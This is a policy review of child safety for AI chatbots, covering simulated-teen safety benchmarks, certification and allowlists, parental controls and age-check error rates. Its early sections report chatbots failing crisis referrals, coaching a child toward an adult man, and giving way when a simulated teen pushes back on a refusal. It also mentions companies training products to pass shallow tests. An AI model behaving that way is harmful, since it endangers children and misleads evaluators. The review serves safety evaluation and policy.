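*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, is the largest recent test of chatbots on simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, such as a teenager who hints at suicide or asks for a diagnosis. One AI model played the teenager, and another judged the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

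The researchers split each conversation into copies at important moments. If the chatbot offered help, for example, the teenager accepted it in one copy and declined it in another, to show how much the outcome depended on the teenager's reaction. They ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots, or about 900 per chatbot under each of two conditions. With that many conversations, even a chatbot with a perfect score could still have had a failure rate of up to about 1 in 300.

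No chatbot came close to a perfect score. The overall failure rate was 43.3% when the chatbot had no special instructions and 24.9% when it had a prompt saying that the user was a teenager and setting out safety rules. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

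The prompt worked much better for some dangers than others. It cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15% and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. But chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without the prompt. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it.

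These rates overstate how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, and a chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. Mock and colleagues also tested the underlying models, whereas consumer apps may add their own filters. The AI judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement was weaker on whether a reply was good enough. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, one AI judge passed 16% of responses while the others passed 33% to 39%.

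Tests on finished apps have not been much more encouraging. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps in their default settings. An AI playing a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 held 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks, and an AI judge failed 47% of the conversations. The best app got a B. Seven apps coached the child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without any warning.

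Four conversations per risk are enough to expose an unsafe app but far too few to show that an app is safe, because one that passed all four could still fail in about half of such conversations. KORA also found that apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, which is a reason to distrust any certifier that relies on a questionnaire.

Other tests used simpler methods:

- *CAREBench* (2026) put written prompts containing less obvious child-safety risks, such as grooming and emotional dependency, to leading models and found consequential gaps in every one.
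- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in late 2025 on accounts posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence. Eight were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude did best, but IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* puts the share of its responses that discouraged violence at only 76%. The companies have since released newer models.
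- Researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps for Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*. The apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots, although those that involved licensed human professionals did better.

The ChatGPT for Teens assessment used more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. It fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Line harms.

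OpenAI disputes the result, complaining that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute also faulted ChatGPT because teenagers could leave Study Mode during hours that a parent had set aside for it, while OpenAI said it had designed the feature to be flexible. An official certifier would need to publish its standard in advance and hear appeals, especially since wrongly refusing a chatbot would shut children out of a useful service.

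### Which products would pass

None of the products in these tests would pass a standard of zero failures, and ChatGPT for Teens would also fail the institute's 95% standard. The institute has rated Google Search's AI features Unacceptable. A device can't separate the AI answers from the ordinary results, so an allowlist that strictly followed the institute's ratings would have to exclude the search engine.

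An allowlist that admitted anything rated Moderate or better would include Claude. School apps are also plausible candidates, since they did better than companions and assistants in KORA's test. A tutoring app would still need to pass the crisis tests, because children may confide in it.

Telling the chatbot that its user is a child seems to help a great deal. All 18 chatbots in SAFE-Teen failed less often with the teen-aware prompt. Arif and colleagues found something similar for younger children. The 13 models they tested scored between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5 when nothing suggested the user was a child, and above 3.8 when an instruction gave the age range.

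A plain allowlist decides whether a chatbot opens but doesn't tell the chatbot who is using it. The father in the earlier example could approve a chatbot with an excellent teenage mode, and his daughter could still get the adult version if her account gave the wrong age. A certifier could avoid this problem by approving only separate apps that treat every user as a child, or by requiring approved chatbots to follow an age signal from the device.

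### Earlier lists and seals

In 2002 Congress created .kids.us, a set of web addresses reserved for material suitable for children under 13. Neustar, the company that ran the .us addresses, reviewed the sites. The rules banned links to the outside web and restricted chat. Publishers had to pay for a special site that few children visited. Few publishers took part, so the government suspended the scheme in 2012.

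The German list fragFINN has lasted much longer. Companies and trade associations launched it in 2007 with government support. Media educators check existing websites, and primary-school children can search and browse the approved ones. This probably worked better because publishers didn't have to build anything new. Reviewers can also read a children's website more or less in full, which helps.

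A list of chatbots could include existing products, as fragFINN does, but most of those do badly in their default form. If the list required special versions for children, it might attract as few companies as .kids.us did. Chatbot makers have a stronger incentive to take part, though. The institute found that 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 said they had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI has already built a teenage mode without a list requiring it.

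Paid certificates also risk *adverse selection*, in which the companies most eager to buy a certificate are the ones that least deserve it. Dubious websites need a seal to win customers' trust more than well-known ones do, and they will get one if the certifier does little checking. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared seal holders with independent data on website safety. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The BBBOnline seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

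An obscure companion app would have the same motive to buy a child-safety certificate. Stricter checks would help, and so would testing every significant chatbot whether or not its maker applied. The institute and KORA already choose which products to test, and the SAFE KIDS Act would require audits of all providers. But the bill would let a provider substitute a comparable "independent certification" if the FTC accepts it. If the FTC accepted these too readily, providers could choose the most lenient certifier.

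### Whether children's versions get less care

In *AI & Child Safety*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that special products for children would be safe. Leicht's example is YouTube Kids, which has sometimes shown children disturbing videos. Leicht argues that a company oversees its main product carefully, while the children's version becomes a less valuable sideline. Parents then trust the label and scrutinize the product less too.

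The test results support only part of this. Specialised products for the young have generally done better than the alternatives, as with KORA's school apps. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) ranked ChatKids, a children's product, first of 15 chatbots, but its score was still poor, at only 68%.

A company can also keep its children's version from being neglected by running it on its main model. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, prompts and filters on top of ordinary ChatGPT, so teenagers benefit when OpenAI improves the model. This doesn't guarantee careful work either. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that the launch felt like a marketing announcement without the engineering work to back it up.

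Regular testing would address neglect better, because it would catch a children's version that had fallen behind. Leicht accepts outside testing and favours private regulators licensed by the government, which would be close to a supervised certifier. But Leicht warns that companies can train their products to do well on shallow tests, and that there are too few evaluators today to test quickly and thoroughly. KORA's benchmark shows the trade-off in making tests public. It is free and open, and KORA reports that one company, Pebble, switched model providers after seeing the benchmark's results. But a certifier would have to keep some of its test conversations secret, or companies could prepare for the exact questions.

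Leicht's point about parents is harder to answer, because a better certificate would probably make them relax even more. A parent who sees "approved for ages 13 and up" may stop asking what the child and the chatbot talk about. A certifier could publish what a product failed on along with the overall verdict, and could let approval expire unless the product passed again after each major update. Unlike a printed label, an allowlist can enforce that expiry, since the device could stop opening the chatbot when its certificate expired.

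## Whether families use parental controls, and what the controls achieve

Even a well-certified allowlist protects only the children whose devices enforce it. Parents have had filters, time limits and app approvals for years, but in surveys fewer than half say they use them on any given type of device. Company records suggest that far fewer use the controls inside individual apps.

### How many families use the controls

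In 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit whose members include technology companies, surveyed families with children aged 10 to 17. The survey provides the best recent American figures on parental controls by device. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a March hearing, presents the results alongside figures from social apps. Lueks and colleagues also cite an older survey by the polling company Ipsos.

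| Control | Reported use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone screen-time controls | 47% of parents | FOSI survey, 2025 |
| Desktop computer controls | 46% of parents | FOSI survey, 2025 |
| Games console controls | 35% of parents | FOSI survey, 2025 |
| Controls on microblogging apps | About 25% of parents | Ipsos survey, 2023 |
| Controls on chat-based apps | About 20% of parents | Ipsos survey, 2023 |
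| Instagram supervision | Under 10% of teen accounts | Account data, end of 2022 |
| Discord and Snapchat monitoring tools | Under 1% of minors | Company figures, 2024 |

Other company evidence is consistent with the figures at the bottom of the table. Several platforms told the Australian government-funded *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) that only a small percentage of eligible child accounts had parental controls switched on. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that, according to Meta's own data, people in virtual reality "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools".

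The surveys and the account data can both be right, because they measure different things. A mother who sets a bedtime on her son's phone counts as using parental controls in FOSI's survey, but Snapchat counts her only if she has also linked her account to his. She may have decided that the phone's controls were enough, or she may not know that Snapchat has any. Ipsos found that about 70% of parents knew about controls on video-streaming services, but only 43% knew about them on gaming apps and on apps for sharing videos and images.

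Parents also have reason to overstate what they do, and they may not know that a setting has lapsed. Many are poorly informed about their teenager's chatbot use. In Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, 51% of American parents thought their teenager used chatbots and 31% weren't sure, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Company figures miss children who lie about their age. A 12-year-old who signed up as a 25-year-old isn't counted as a minor, so the true share of children under supervision may be even lower than the company reports.

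FOSI's 47% is an upper limit on the share of parents who use an allowlist, because it includes parents who only limit phone hours and whose children can still open any chatbot during the allowed times.

FOSI's headline figures combine 10-year-olds with 17-year-olds, so the evidence on differences by age is indirect. Computing at School's *Understanding media use among children aged 3–11*, a summary of a 2025 Ofcom report, reports that 93% of parents have at least one rule about their child's online activity. Parents supervise younger children directly more often, and rely more on conversation with older ones. Children tend to get phones as this change begins. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 56% of 10-year-olds owned a mobile phone, compared with 83% of 11-year-olds.

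That first phone is a good time to set up an allowlist, but it won't be the child's only device. Among British children aged 8 to 17 who go online, 59% use a tablet to do so, 55% a games console and 51% a laptop. The California paper reports that 60% of American parents of children under 12 say their child uses a smartphone, most often the parent's own.

### Why parents leave them off

Some parents have decided against controls for reasons that better menus wouldn't address. Ipsos found that 60% of parents who didn't use controls trusted their children to make good decisions online. Others worry about damaging that trust, and in a survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, 44% of parents thought controls would invade their child's privacy.

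Parental controls might help some families, but the California paper calls them underused, difficult to navigate and often ineffective. It attributes much of this to each app having its own controls, which cover only that app. American teenagers use 40 apps on average. A stranger can meet a child in a game, then continue the conversation on Discord and Instagram, without any one company seeing the whole exchange. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who writes about teenagers and technology, called setting up the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration". FOSI and others report that some parents ask their children for help.

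Providers in the Australian trial said that parents often switch on parental controls only after something has gone wrong. More than 4 in 10 American children aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media (2026) that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

### Supervision on ChatGPT

A parent can set up an allowlist alone, but ChatGPT's parental controls also require the teenager's agreement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent sends an invitation and can manage the teenager's settings only after the teenager accepts it. Teenagers can also invite a parent. A 14-year-old who doesn't want supervision can decline, so linked accounts will probably be most common in families that already talk about supervision.

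According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a parent whose account is linked to their teen's can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation, but can't read the conversations. The parent therefore depends on OpenAI's alerts to learn of a crisis.

Those alerts did badly in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a newly linked account and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. No alert reached the parent's account. Other testers talked for up to an hour with the same result. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covers one part of the testing. Fowler counts four alerts across a broader set, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

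OpenAI's objection about slow account linking doesn't explain every failed alert, since Fowler reports failures well after the first few hours. Even if it explains the others, a parent who links accounts on the evening she first gets worried may have no working alert that night.

### What studies of effect have found

Household filters have been studied the most carefully. In 2018 the Oxford researchers Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash published two analyses of whether children in homes with filters saw less sexual material online. The first used interviews with nearly 19,000 European children and suggested a small protective effect. The second used data from about 1,000 British adolescents and their caregivers, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. It did not find the small benefit, and they concluded that filters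 made no practical difference.

Both analyses were observational. Parents chose whether to filter, and some probably did so because their child had already come across pornography or seemed likely to look for it, which would hide a real benefit. Still, if filters blocked most of what children would otherwise see, samples of this size should have shown a substantial gap between homes with filters and homes without.

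There is little wider research on parental controls, given how many products exist. The California paper quotes a 2023 evidence review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, who looked for studies that compared children's online experiences before and after their parents started using controls. They found one, and it reported no effect. Most of the other research asked parents whether they were satisfied, and their answers were a mix of positive, neutral and negative.

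Meta's internal study, Project MYST, is the best known because lawyers suing the company obtained it. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that Meta and the University of Chicago followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. The researchers found no link between parental supervision, as reported by either the parents or the teenagers, and the teenagers' ability to regulate their attention to social media.

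The American Bazaar took this to mean that parents' efforts make little difference, and Lueks and colleagues write that supervision tools had "little measurable impact", but a survey can't show that. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist whom New Mexico paid to testify against Meta, told the jury that heavy users were more likely to have parents trying to supervise them. If parents step in because a child is already hooked, supervision could be helping somewhat and the figures would still show no benefit. Meta also objects to how others use its research, saying in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers have cited its internal documents selectively.

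MYST also measured compulsive use, but that measure provides little evidence about whether a control that blocks an app keeps a child from using it.

The Australian trial comes closer to answering that question, but for ethical reasons it took place in a laboratory rather than in real homes. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, examined 11 providers of parental controls through demonstrations, interviews and simulated users. Software from Qoria blocked pornography, adult YouTube videos and sites offering virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's connection. It was less effective at blocking searches for remote-desktop tools, torrent downloaders and new or unlisted browsers. Another product, Assure ID, passed every test it was given, but it works only as a Chrome extension.

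These are the only causal findings in the group. When testers switch a filter on and a page stops loading, the filter is the reason. But the trial did not simulate children's attempts to get round the controls, and one provider admitted that 13- to 16-year-olds had been able to uninstall its supervision app on Android. The California paper cites a 2024 British finding that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade their parents' supervision.

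Research on household rules is no more encouraging about restriction alone. Lueks and colleagues review studies in which strict limits on social media didn't reliably prevent problem use, while discussion between parents and children tended to go with better outcomes. These findings are also correlations, and families that can discuss social media calmly probably have other advantages that could explain the better outcomes.

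### Whether default settings would fix the problem

If so few parents opt in, companies could switch the controls on for every child and let parents opt out. The California paper recommends this, partly on grounds of fairness, because a parent with two jobs or limited English is less likely to find the right menu. Stronger controls would help less if parents still had to find them. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports a proposed settlement in which Meta would pay 52 attorneys general up to $18 billion and strengthen its parental controls, but the last public figure for Instagram suggests that parents were using the controls on fewer than one in ten teen accounts.

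Nobody knows how many parents would switch the controls off again. The existing defaults for young people's accounts mostly show whether the protection works once it is on.

Meta puts teenagers on Instagram into accounts with extra protections without waiting for a parent to act, but these protections often seem not to work. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, tested Meta's safety tools in 2025 and judged 64% of them ineffective. It found that only 17% worked as described.

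The Youth AI Safety Institute's before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens provides better evidence. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. After the launch, ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of replies, down from 33%. Referrals to a medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks, but it shows that a default setting can apply to every user it is meant for and still lead to worse help.

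Defaults also miss children whose accounts give the wrong age. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stated that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version. A default on the phone could do better if the parent enters the child's age at setup, though a hand-me-down phone still signed in to an adult's account would have the same problem.

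Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to protect children from harmful material whether or not their parents do anything. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, surveyed 11- to 17-year-olds a few months before and a few months after the change. The share who recalled seeing the most harmful kinds of content was 30% before and 31% after. The share who had seen something inappropriate that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. Neither measure fell sharply, though there was no comparison group and a few months may be too short to show the effect.

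Some parents would switch off an allowlist. In Ofcom's research, a quarter of parents said they would let their child use social media below the minimum age. Lueks and colleagues expect other parents to give in to pressure from their child.

Families who have an allowlist only because it is on by default may also benefit less from it. Suppose, generously, that 47% of parents now run an allowlist, that 75% of their children use only the listed device, and that the list works for 90% of those children. The share protected is 0.47 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 32%. A default that raised coverage to 85% would lift the share to 57% if the other two rates stayed the same. But the added families didn't choose the list, and they probably watch other devices less closely. If only half of their children used only the listed device, the total would be about 49%, which is still a big improvement on 32%.

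### Children whose parents can't or won't protect them

Safeguards that depend on parents work best for children who are already well protected. The California paper cites research showing that parents with more money, education and social connections are better able to use the most effective strategies. The Australian trial also identified possible difficulties for families who share devices, and for multigenerational and First Nations households where the adult in charge may not be the parent the software expects.

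Children with additional needs, such as a disability or special educational needs, may need more than standard parental control settings. Internet Matters (2026), a British non-profit funded by internet companies, reports that 79% of these children had experienced online harm, compared with 63% of other children. They also reported more benefits from being online, so it is harder for their parents to decide what to approve, and those parents often have less time to decide.

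An overburdened parent could easily approve every request to stop the messages, and an absent parent may never see the requests. If the device blocks unapproved apps, the child is protected but can't open anything new, including a homework tool. Schools or social workers could take over the approvals for some of these children, but the main consumer products are designed for family accounts.

A parent can also be the danger. Lueks and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ children who look for support without their parents knowing. If a girl whose father hits her had to ask him for access to a helpline's website, he would learn that she was seeking help. Most of the systems in the Australian trial didn't verify that the adult setting the controls was the child's guardian, so a controlling relative or an older boyfriend could also set them up.

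Phone makers could easily fix part of this by putting helplines and advice services permanently on every allowlist, where parents can't remove them, and by leaving visits to them out of activity reports. Age checks have a clearer advantage for neglected children, because a chatbot that blocks minors also blocks those with inattentive parents, unless a parent helps the child through the check.

### How far the findings apply to allowlists

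Nearly all of this research concerns filters, time limits and supervision. Allowlists have been studied much less, and some of the older findings apply to them better than others do.

Uptake of allowlists is probably low too, and may be lower than for filters. Parents can set up a filter with one decision, but an allowlist requires a decision for each new app and, in its strict form, each new website. Older children may also resist an allowlist more. YouTube Kids is one of the few mass-market allowlists, because parents have been able to limit it to videos they choose since 2018. In a 2019 survey, 23% of American 8- to 12-year-olds used YouTube Kids and 76% used ordinary YouTube. These figures don't show how many parents used the allowlist feature, but they suggest that children leave a restricted product early if the full one is available.

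The poor results for filters apply only partly to allowlists. The filters Przybylski and Nash studied could fail because they missed a site or because the child saw the material on a friend's phone, and an allowlist fixes only the first problem. An allowlist of apps would also block the unlisted browsers that caused problems for Qoria's filter. An allowlist should therefore work better than a filter on the child's own device, but nobody has measured how much better in ordinary homes.

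Project MYST is mainly relevant to services already on the allowlist, such as an approved ChatGPT, which the family still has to supervise. The evidence for parental controls is weakest for these services.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. The Australian organisers avoided live tests partly because a short trial might restrict children unfairly and leave families no time to adapt. Researchers could instead recruit families who were about to buy a first phone and wanted some form of control, then choose at random which phones came with the allowlist on. After six months, they could compare how many children in each group had used a companion chatbot on any device, and count how many parents had turned the allowlist off.

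## How age checks work on chatbots and how often they fail

An age check can protect a child whose parents have never set up parental controls. The service, rather than the parent, has to find out the user's age, and it has to do so without turning away too many adults. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from pornography sites, dating apps and social media, where legislators required checks before they turned to chatbots.

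### The main methods

To check an identity document, the service asks the user to photograph a passport or driving licence and then take a live selfie. Software reads the birth date and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. A *liveness check* looks for signs that a person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Usually an outside company does this work and tells the service only whether the user passed. A genuine document gives an exact age, but many people, especially minors, don't own one. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) note in *X-rated Compliance Theater* that some adult sites ask for the document without a selfie, so they can't tell whether it belongs to the user.

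Other records can replace an identity document. A bank has its customer's birth date on file and can confirm that she is over 18. Mobile networks and credit card companies can do something similar. Some services estimate a user's age from how long their email address has existed. Ofcom calls this email-based age estimation and treats it separately from inference.

A facial age check requires only a camera, and the user doesn't have to give her name. She takes a selfie, and the software checks that it shows a live person and then estimates her age from her features.

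Inference requires even less from the user, who at first enters only a birth date. The service's software then analyses how the account is used and keeps revising its estimate of the user's age. If the estimate is uncertain or conflicts with the stated age, the service may ask for a selfie or a document. A child has to use the service for a while before the software has enough data to make an estimate, so Ofcom considers inference unsuitable for pornography sites, which have to keep children out from the first visit.

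With a reusable proof, the user goes through one of the stronger checks once, with a digital identity service, which then confirms her age to other sites so that she doesn't have to show her passport to each one. Some newer designs hide her identity from the site altogether. Few people have used reusable proofs. They made up 2% of completed checks on the pornography services that Ofcom studied, and one provider dropped the option after a week because users gave up partway through.

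Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) has the best figures on all these methods. It draws on data that Ofcom ordered 32 services to hand over, of which 19 were pornography services, nine were social media and four were dating. The sample doesn't represent the whole industry.

| Method | Services offering it | Completed checks that judged the user 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Face estimate | 91% | 58% |
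| Identity document with selfie | 84% | 73% |
| Digital identity service (reusable proof) | 38% | 51% |
| Credit card | 34% | 40% |
| Email history | 22% | 56% |
| Inference from behaviour | 13% | Not counted |
| Mobile network | 9% | 44% |
| Bank record | 6% | 96% |

The last column doesn't measure accuracy. A credit card check that 60% of users fail has probably turned away many adults without credit cards, along with some children. A bank check that 96% pass may be accurate, or may attract only people who know they will pass. To work out an error rate, Ofcom would need to know the true ages of the people who failed. Successful appeals would provide some evidence, but only six of the 32 services could say how many they had upheld.

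### Face estimates near 18

Estimates of age from a person's face have a margin of error of a few years, according to Ofcom's most recent figure. Ofcom published it in October in *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), to prepare for Britain's ban on social media for under-16s. Ofcom suggests that platforms back up a face estimate with a second method (Stanciuc, *UK social media ban*, 2026).

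An error of a few years hardly matters for a 45-year-old, but it can decide the result for a 17-year-old. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that the software can't reliably tell whether somebody is just above or just below a threshold, and that a service must therefore refuse anyone who isn't clearly older. Services usually do this with a *challenge age*, similar to the "Challenge 25" policy in British shops. They set the pass mark for the selfie well above 18 and send everyone who falls short to another method, such as a document check.

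To calculate the effect of the pass mark, suppose that the software's estimates centre on the true age and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so that about two-thirds fall within 2.5 years of the true age. This assumption is for illustration and is roughly in line with Ofcom's "few years".

| User | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-year-old passes as an adult | 5% | 0.3% | Almost never |
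| 17-year-old passes as an adult | 34% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 20-year-old has to take a second check | 21% | 66% | 98% |
| 30-year-old has to take a second check | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |

With a pass mark of 18, a third of 17-year-olds pass on one attempt. A pass mark of 25 stops nearly all of them, but nearly every 20-year-old then has to show a document too, so the method loses its main advantage for young adults. Real errors also don't follow a bell curve exactly, because lighting, cameras and differences between groups of people affect them.

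Many services did not use a challenge age. Of the social media services Ofcom examined, five checked age only when a user tried to view adult material, and four of those five used face estimates without a challenge age. Only two of the pornography services did not use a challenge age.

The leading chatbots also have to check for two age limits, because they set a minimum age of 13 and treat 13- to 17-year-olds differently from adults. Face estimates with an error of a few years would confuse many 12-year-olds with 14-year-olds, and few children of that age can prove their age with a document. Even for checking whether users are 16, Ofcom had to drop credit cards, mobile networks and email history from its list of methods, because each shows only that a user is 18. It estimates that 94% of British 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID, but a 13-year-old is much less likely to have any.

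### One thousand users

Small error rates can produce many mistakes. If a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its age check misses 10% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, the check will catch 90 minors and miss ten. It will also flag 45 of the 900 adults, so a third of the 135 people it flags will be adults.

That proportion depends heavily on how many minors use the service, even when the software stays the same:

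| Minors among 1,000 users | Minors who get through | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | About 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 5% |

A homework chatbot with many teenage users could therefore flag people as minors with some confidence. An office assistant using the same software would mostly flag adults, so its maker would be under pressure to make the system flag fewer people, which would also let more minors through.

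Most services let people appeal with a selfie or a document, which corrects some mistakes but creates others. In the main example, if a third of the 45 adults have no document or refuse to send one, 15 of them stay locked out. If one in ten of the 90 minors gets past the appeal with help from an older friend, the number of minors who get in rises from ten to 19, and the system protects 81 of the 100 minors on that service. If services used by a quarter of minors run no check, the share protected across all services falls to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 61%.

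### What chatbot companies use

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes a system that would estimate whether a ChatGPT user is over or under 18. Users it places under 18 get a version that blocks graphic sexual content, and in rare cases of acute distress the company may involve the police. If the estimate is uncertain or based on too little information, the system treats the user as a minor. Adults can prove their age to unlock the full version.

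Defaulting to the teenage version when a user's age is uncertain is right for a child's safety, provided that OpenAI applies the rule strictly. A new account has almost no history, so strict application would put every new user in the teenage version until the software had enough evidence of their age. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't specify how confident the system had to be or give error rates. It admitted that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and called parental controls the most reliable tool for families in the meantime. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer inferring age, which spares most adults a document check that might send them to a competitor.

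Character.AI has also announced that it estimates users' ages itself to keep minors away from unsuitable material. Neither company has disclosed much about how its system works, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of how chatbots treat children. The privacy policies of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity ban children under 13. Google lets younger children use Gemini if a parent consents through a supervised account.

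### An audit of five chatbots

The audit tested whether those bans work in practice. The researchers wrote software that talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity as a user would. They invented children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 and adjusted the spelling to suit each age, so that a 5-year-old might type "i am terning 6 this yer". Some messages stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others only hinted at the child's age, for example by asking for help with second-grade arithmetic or naming a favourite cartoon. For comparison, the researchers also sent messages from imaginary teenagers and adults.

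Researchers asked five chatbots to guess the user's age in 1,050 experiments run in December 2025 and January 2026. The chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time when the child had stated their age. When the child gave only hints, accuracy began at 19% and rose to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some said the user wasn't a child while replying with emojis and slang suited to a 7-year-old.

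The finding that nobody was blocked matters more than the accuracy figures, since recognising a 9-year-old who has just typed "I am 9 years old" takes no special ability. The companies' own policies bar children that young, and the American children's privacy law applies once a company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. The researchers argue that a child stating their age in a chat gives the company that knowledge.

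The accuracy figures are much less useful for predicting how a real gate would perform. The researchers studied teenagers and adults only for contrast, so the figures don't show how many adults a gate would block by mistake. It might block a teacher who pastes in a pupil's question or a novelist who writes in a child's voice. The low accuracy on hints also matters, because a child who wants to stay on a service soon learns not to mention her age.

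Since the audit, OpenAI has launched ChatGPT for Teens, so it now has a finished version for teenagers, but it still seems to have trouble identifying young users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers stayed on the adult version even after stating that they were 13. Users that age are allowed on ChatGPT, unlike the 9-year-old in the audit, but in both tests the user explicitly stated her age and the company didn't act on it.

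### What happened in Britain

Britain has run the largest test of age checks so far. Since July 2025, it has required pornography sites, and social media services that permit certain kinds of harmful material, to use checks that Ofcom calls "highly effective". The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, all of the ten most popular pornography sites had checks. Of the top 100, 64 had them and ten more had blocked British visitors.

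Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with an age check, and 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds. Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier round, before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight.

The other half, 4% of the panel, reached sites that showed pornography without an age check. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in the earlier round but visited 25 sites in the later one. Five children are far too few for firm conclusions, and the trackers couldn't record what a child saw on a friend's phone. Still, it is plausible that age checks work on the sites that use them but lead determined children to look for sites without them.

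Search engines make it easy to find sites without protections. In May 2026, a third of the first-page results for general pornography searches on Google led to such sites. In a similar exercise on Bing in June, more than half did. Both companies have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

The results for dating apps are more worrying because the check itself seems to have failed. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample bar under-18s and estimated users' ages from their faces. Yet 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the law took effect. Visitors spent between one and four hours on each app over the month, which suggests that some got past the check. The December sample was small, at 118 teenagers. Several of the services had no challenge age then and two had no liveness check,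 but they have since begun adding both.

Afterwards, the dating services identified fewer than 0.04% of checked users as minors. Given the 12%, the share is more likely this low because the services rarely found the minors who got in than because almost none got in.

The evidence on inference comes from four social media services that rely on it. Ofcom asked each service how many users it treated as children and compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some of the companies' figures were consistently lower. Part of the gap may come from children who browse without logging in, whom Ofcom counted and the companies generally didn't. Ofcom still concluded that some services may have missed large numbers of children, and it wants them to replace inference or add a stronger method unless they can prove that their inference works. Griffiths (2026), an Ofcom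 official, warned the government in June that evidence from Australia did not yet show that inference could enforce a ban on under-16s.

Ofcom asserts in its summary of the *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that "when implemented properly, highly effective age checks work". The full report is more cautious, describing its findings as early and avoiding a final verdict. Its evidence supports the summary for younger children on pornography sites, but much less well for older teenagers on dating apps.

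### Traffic to sites without checks

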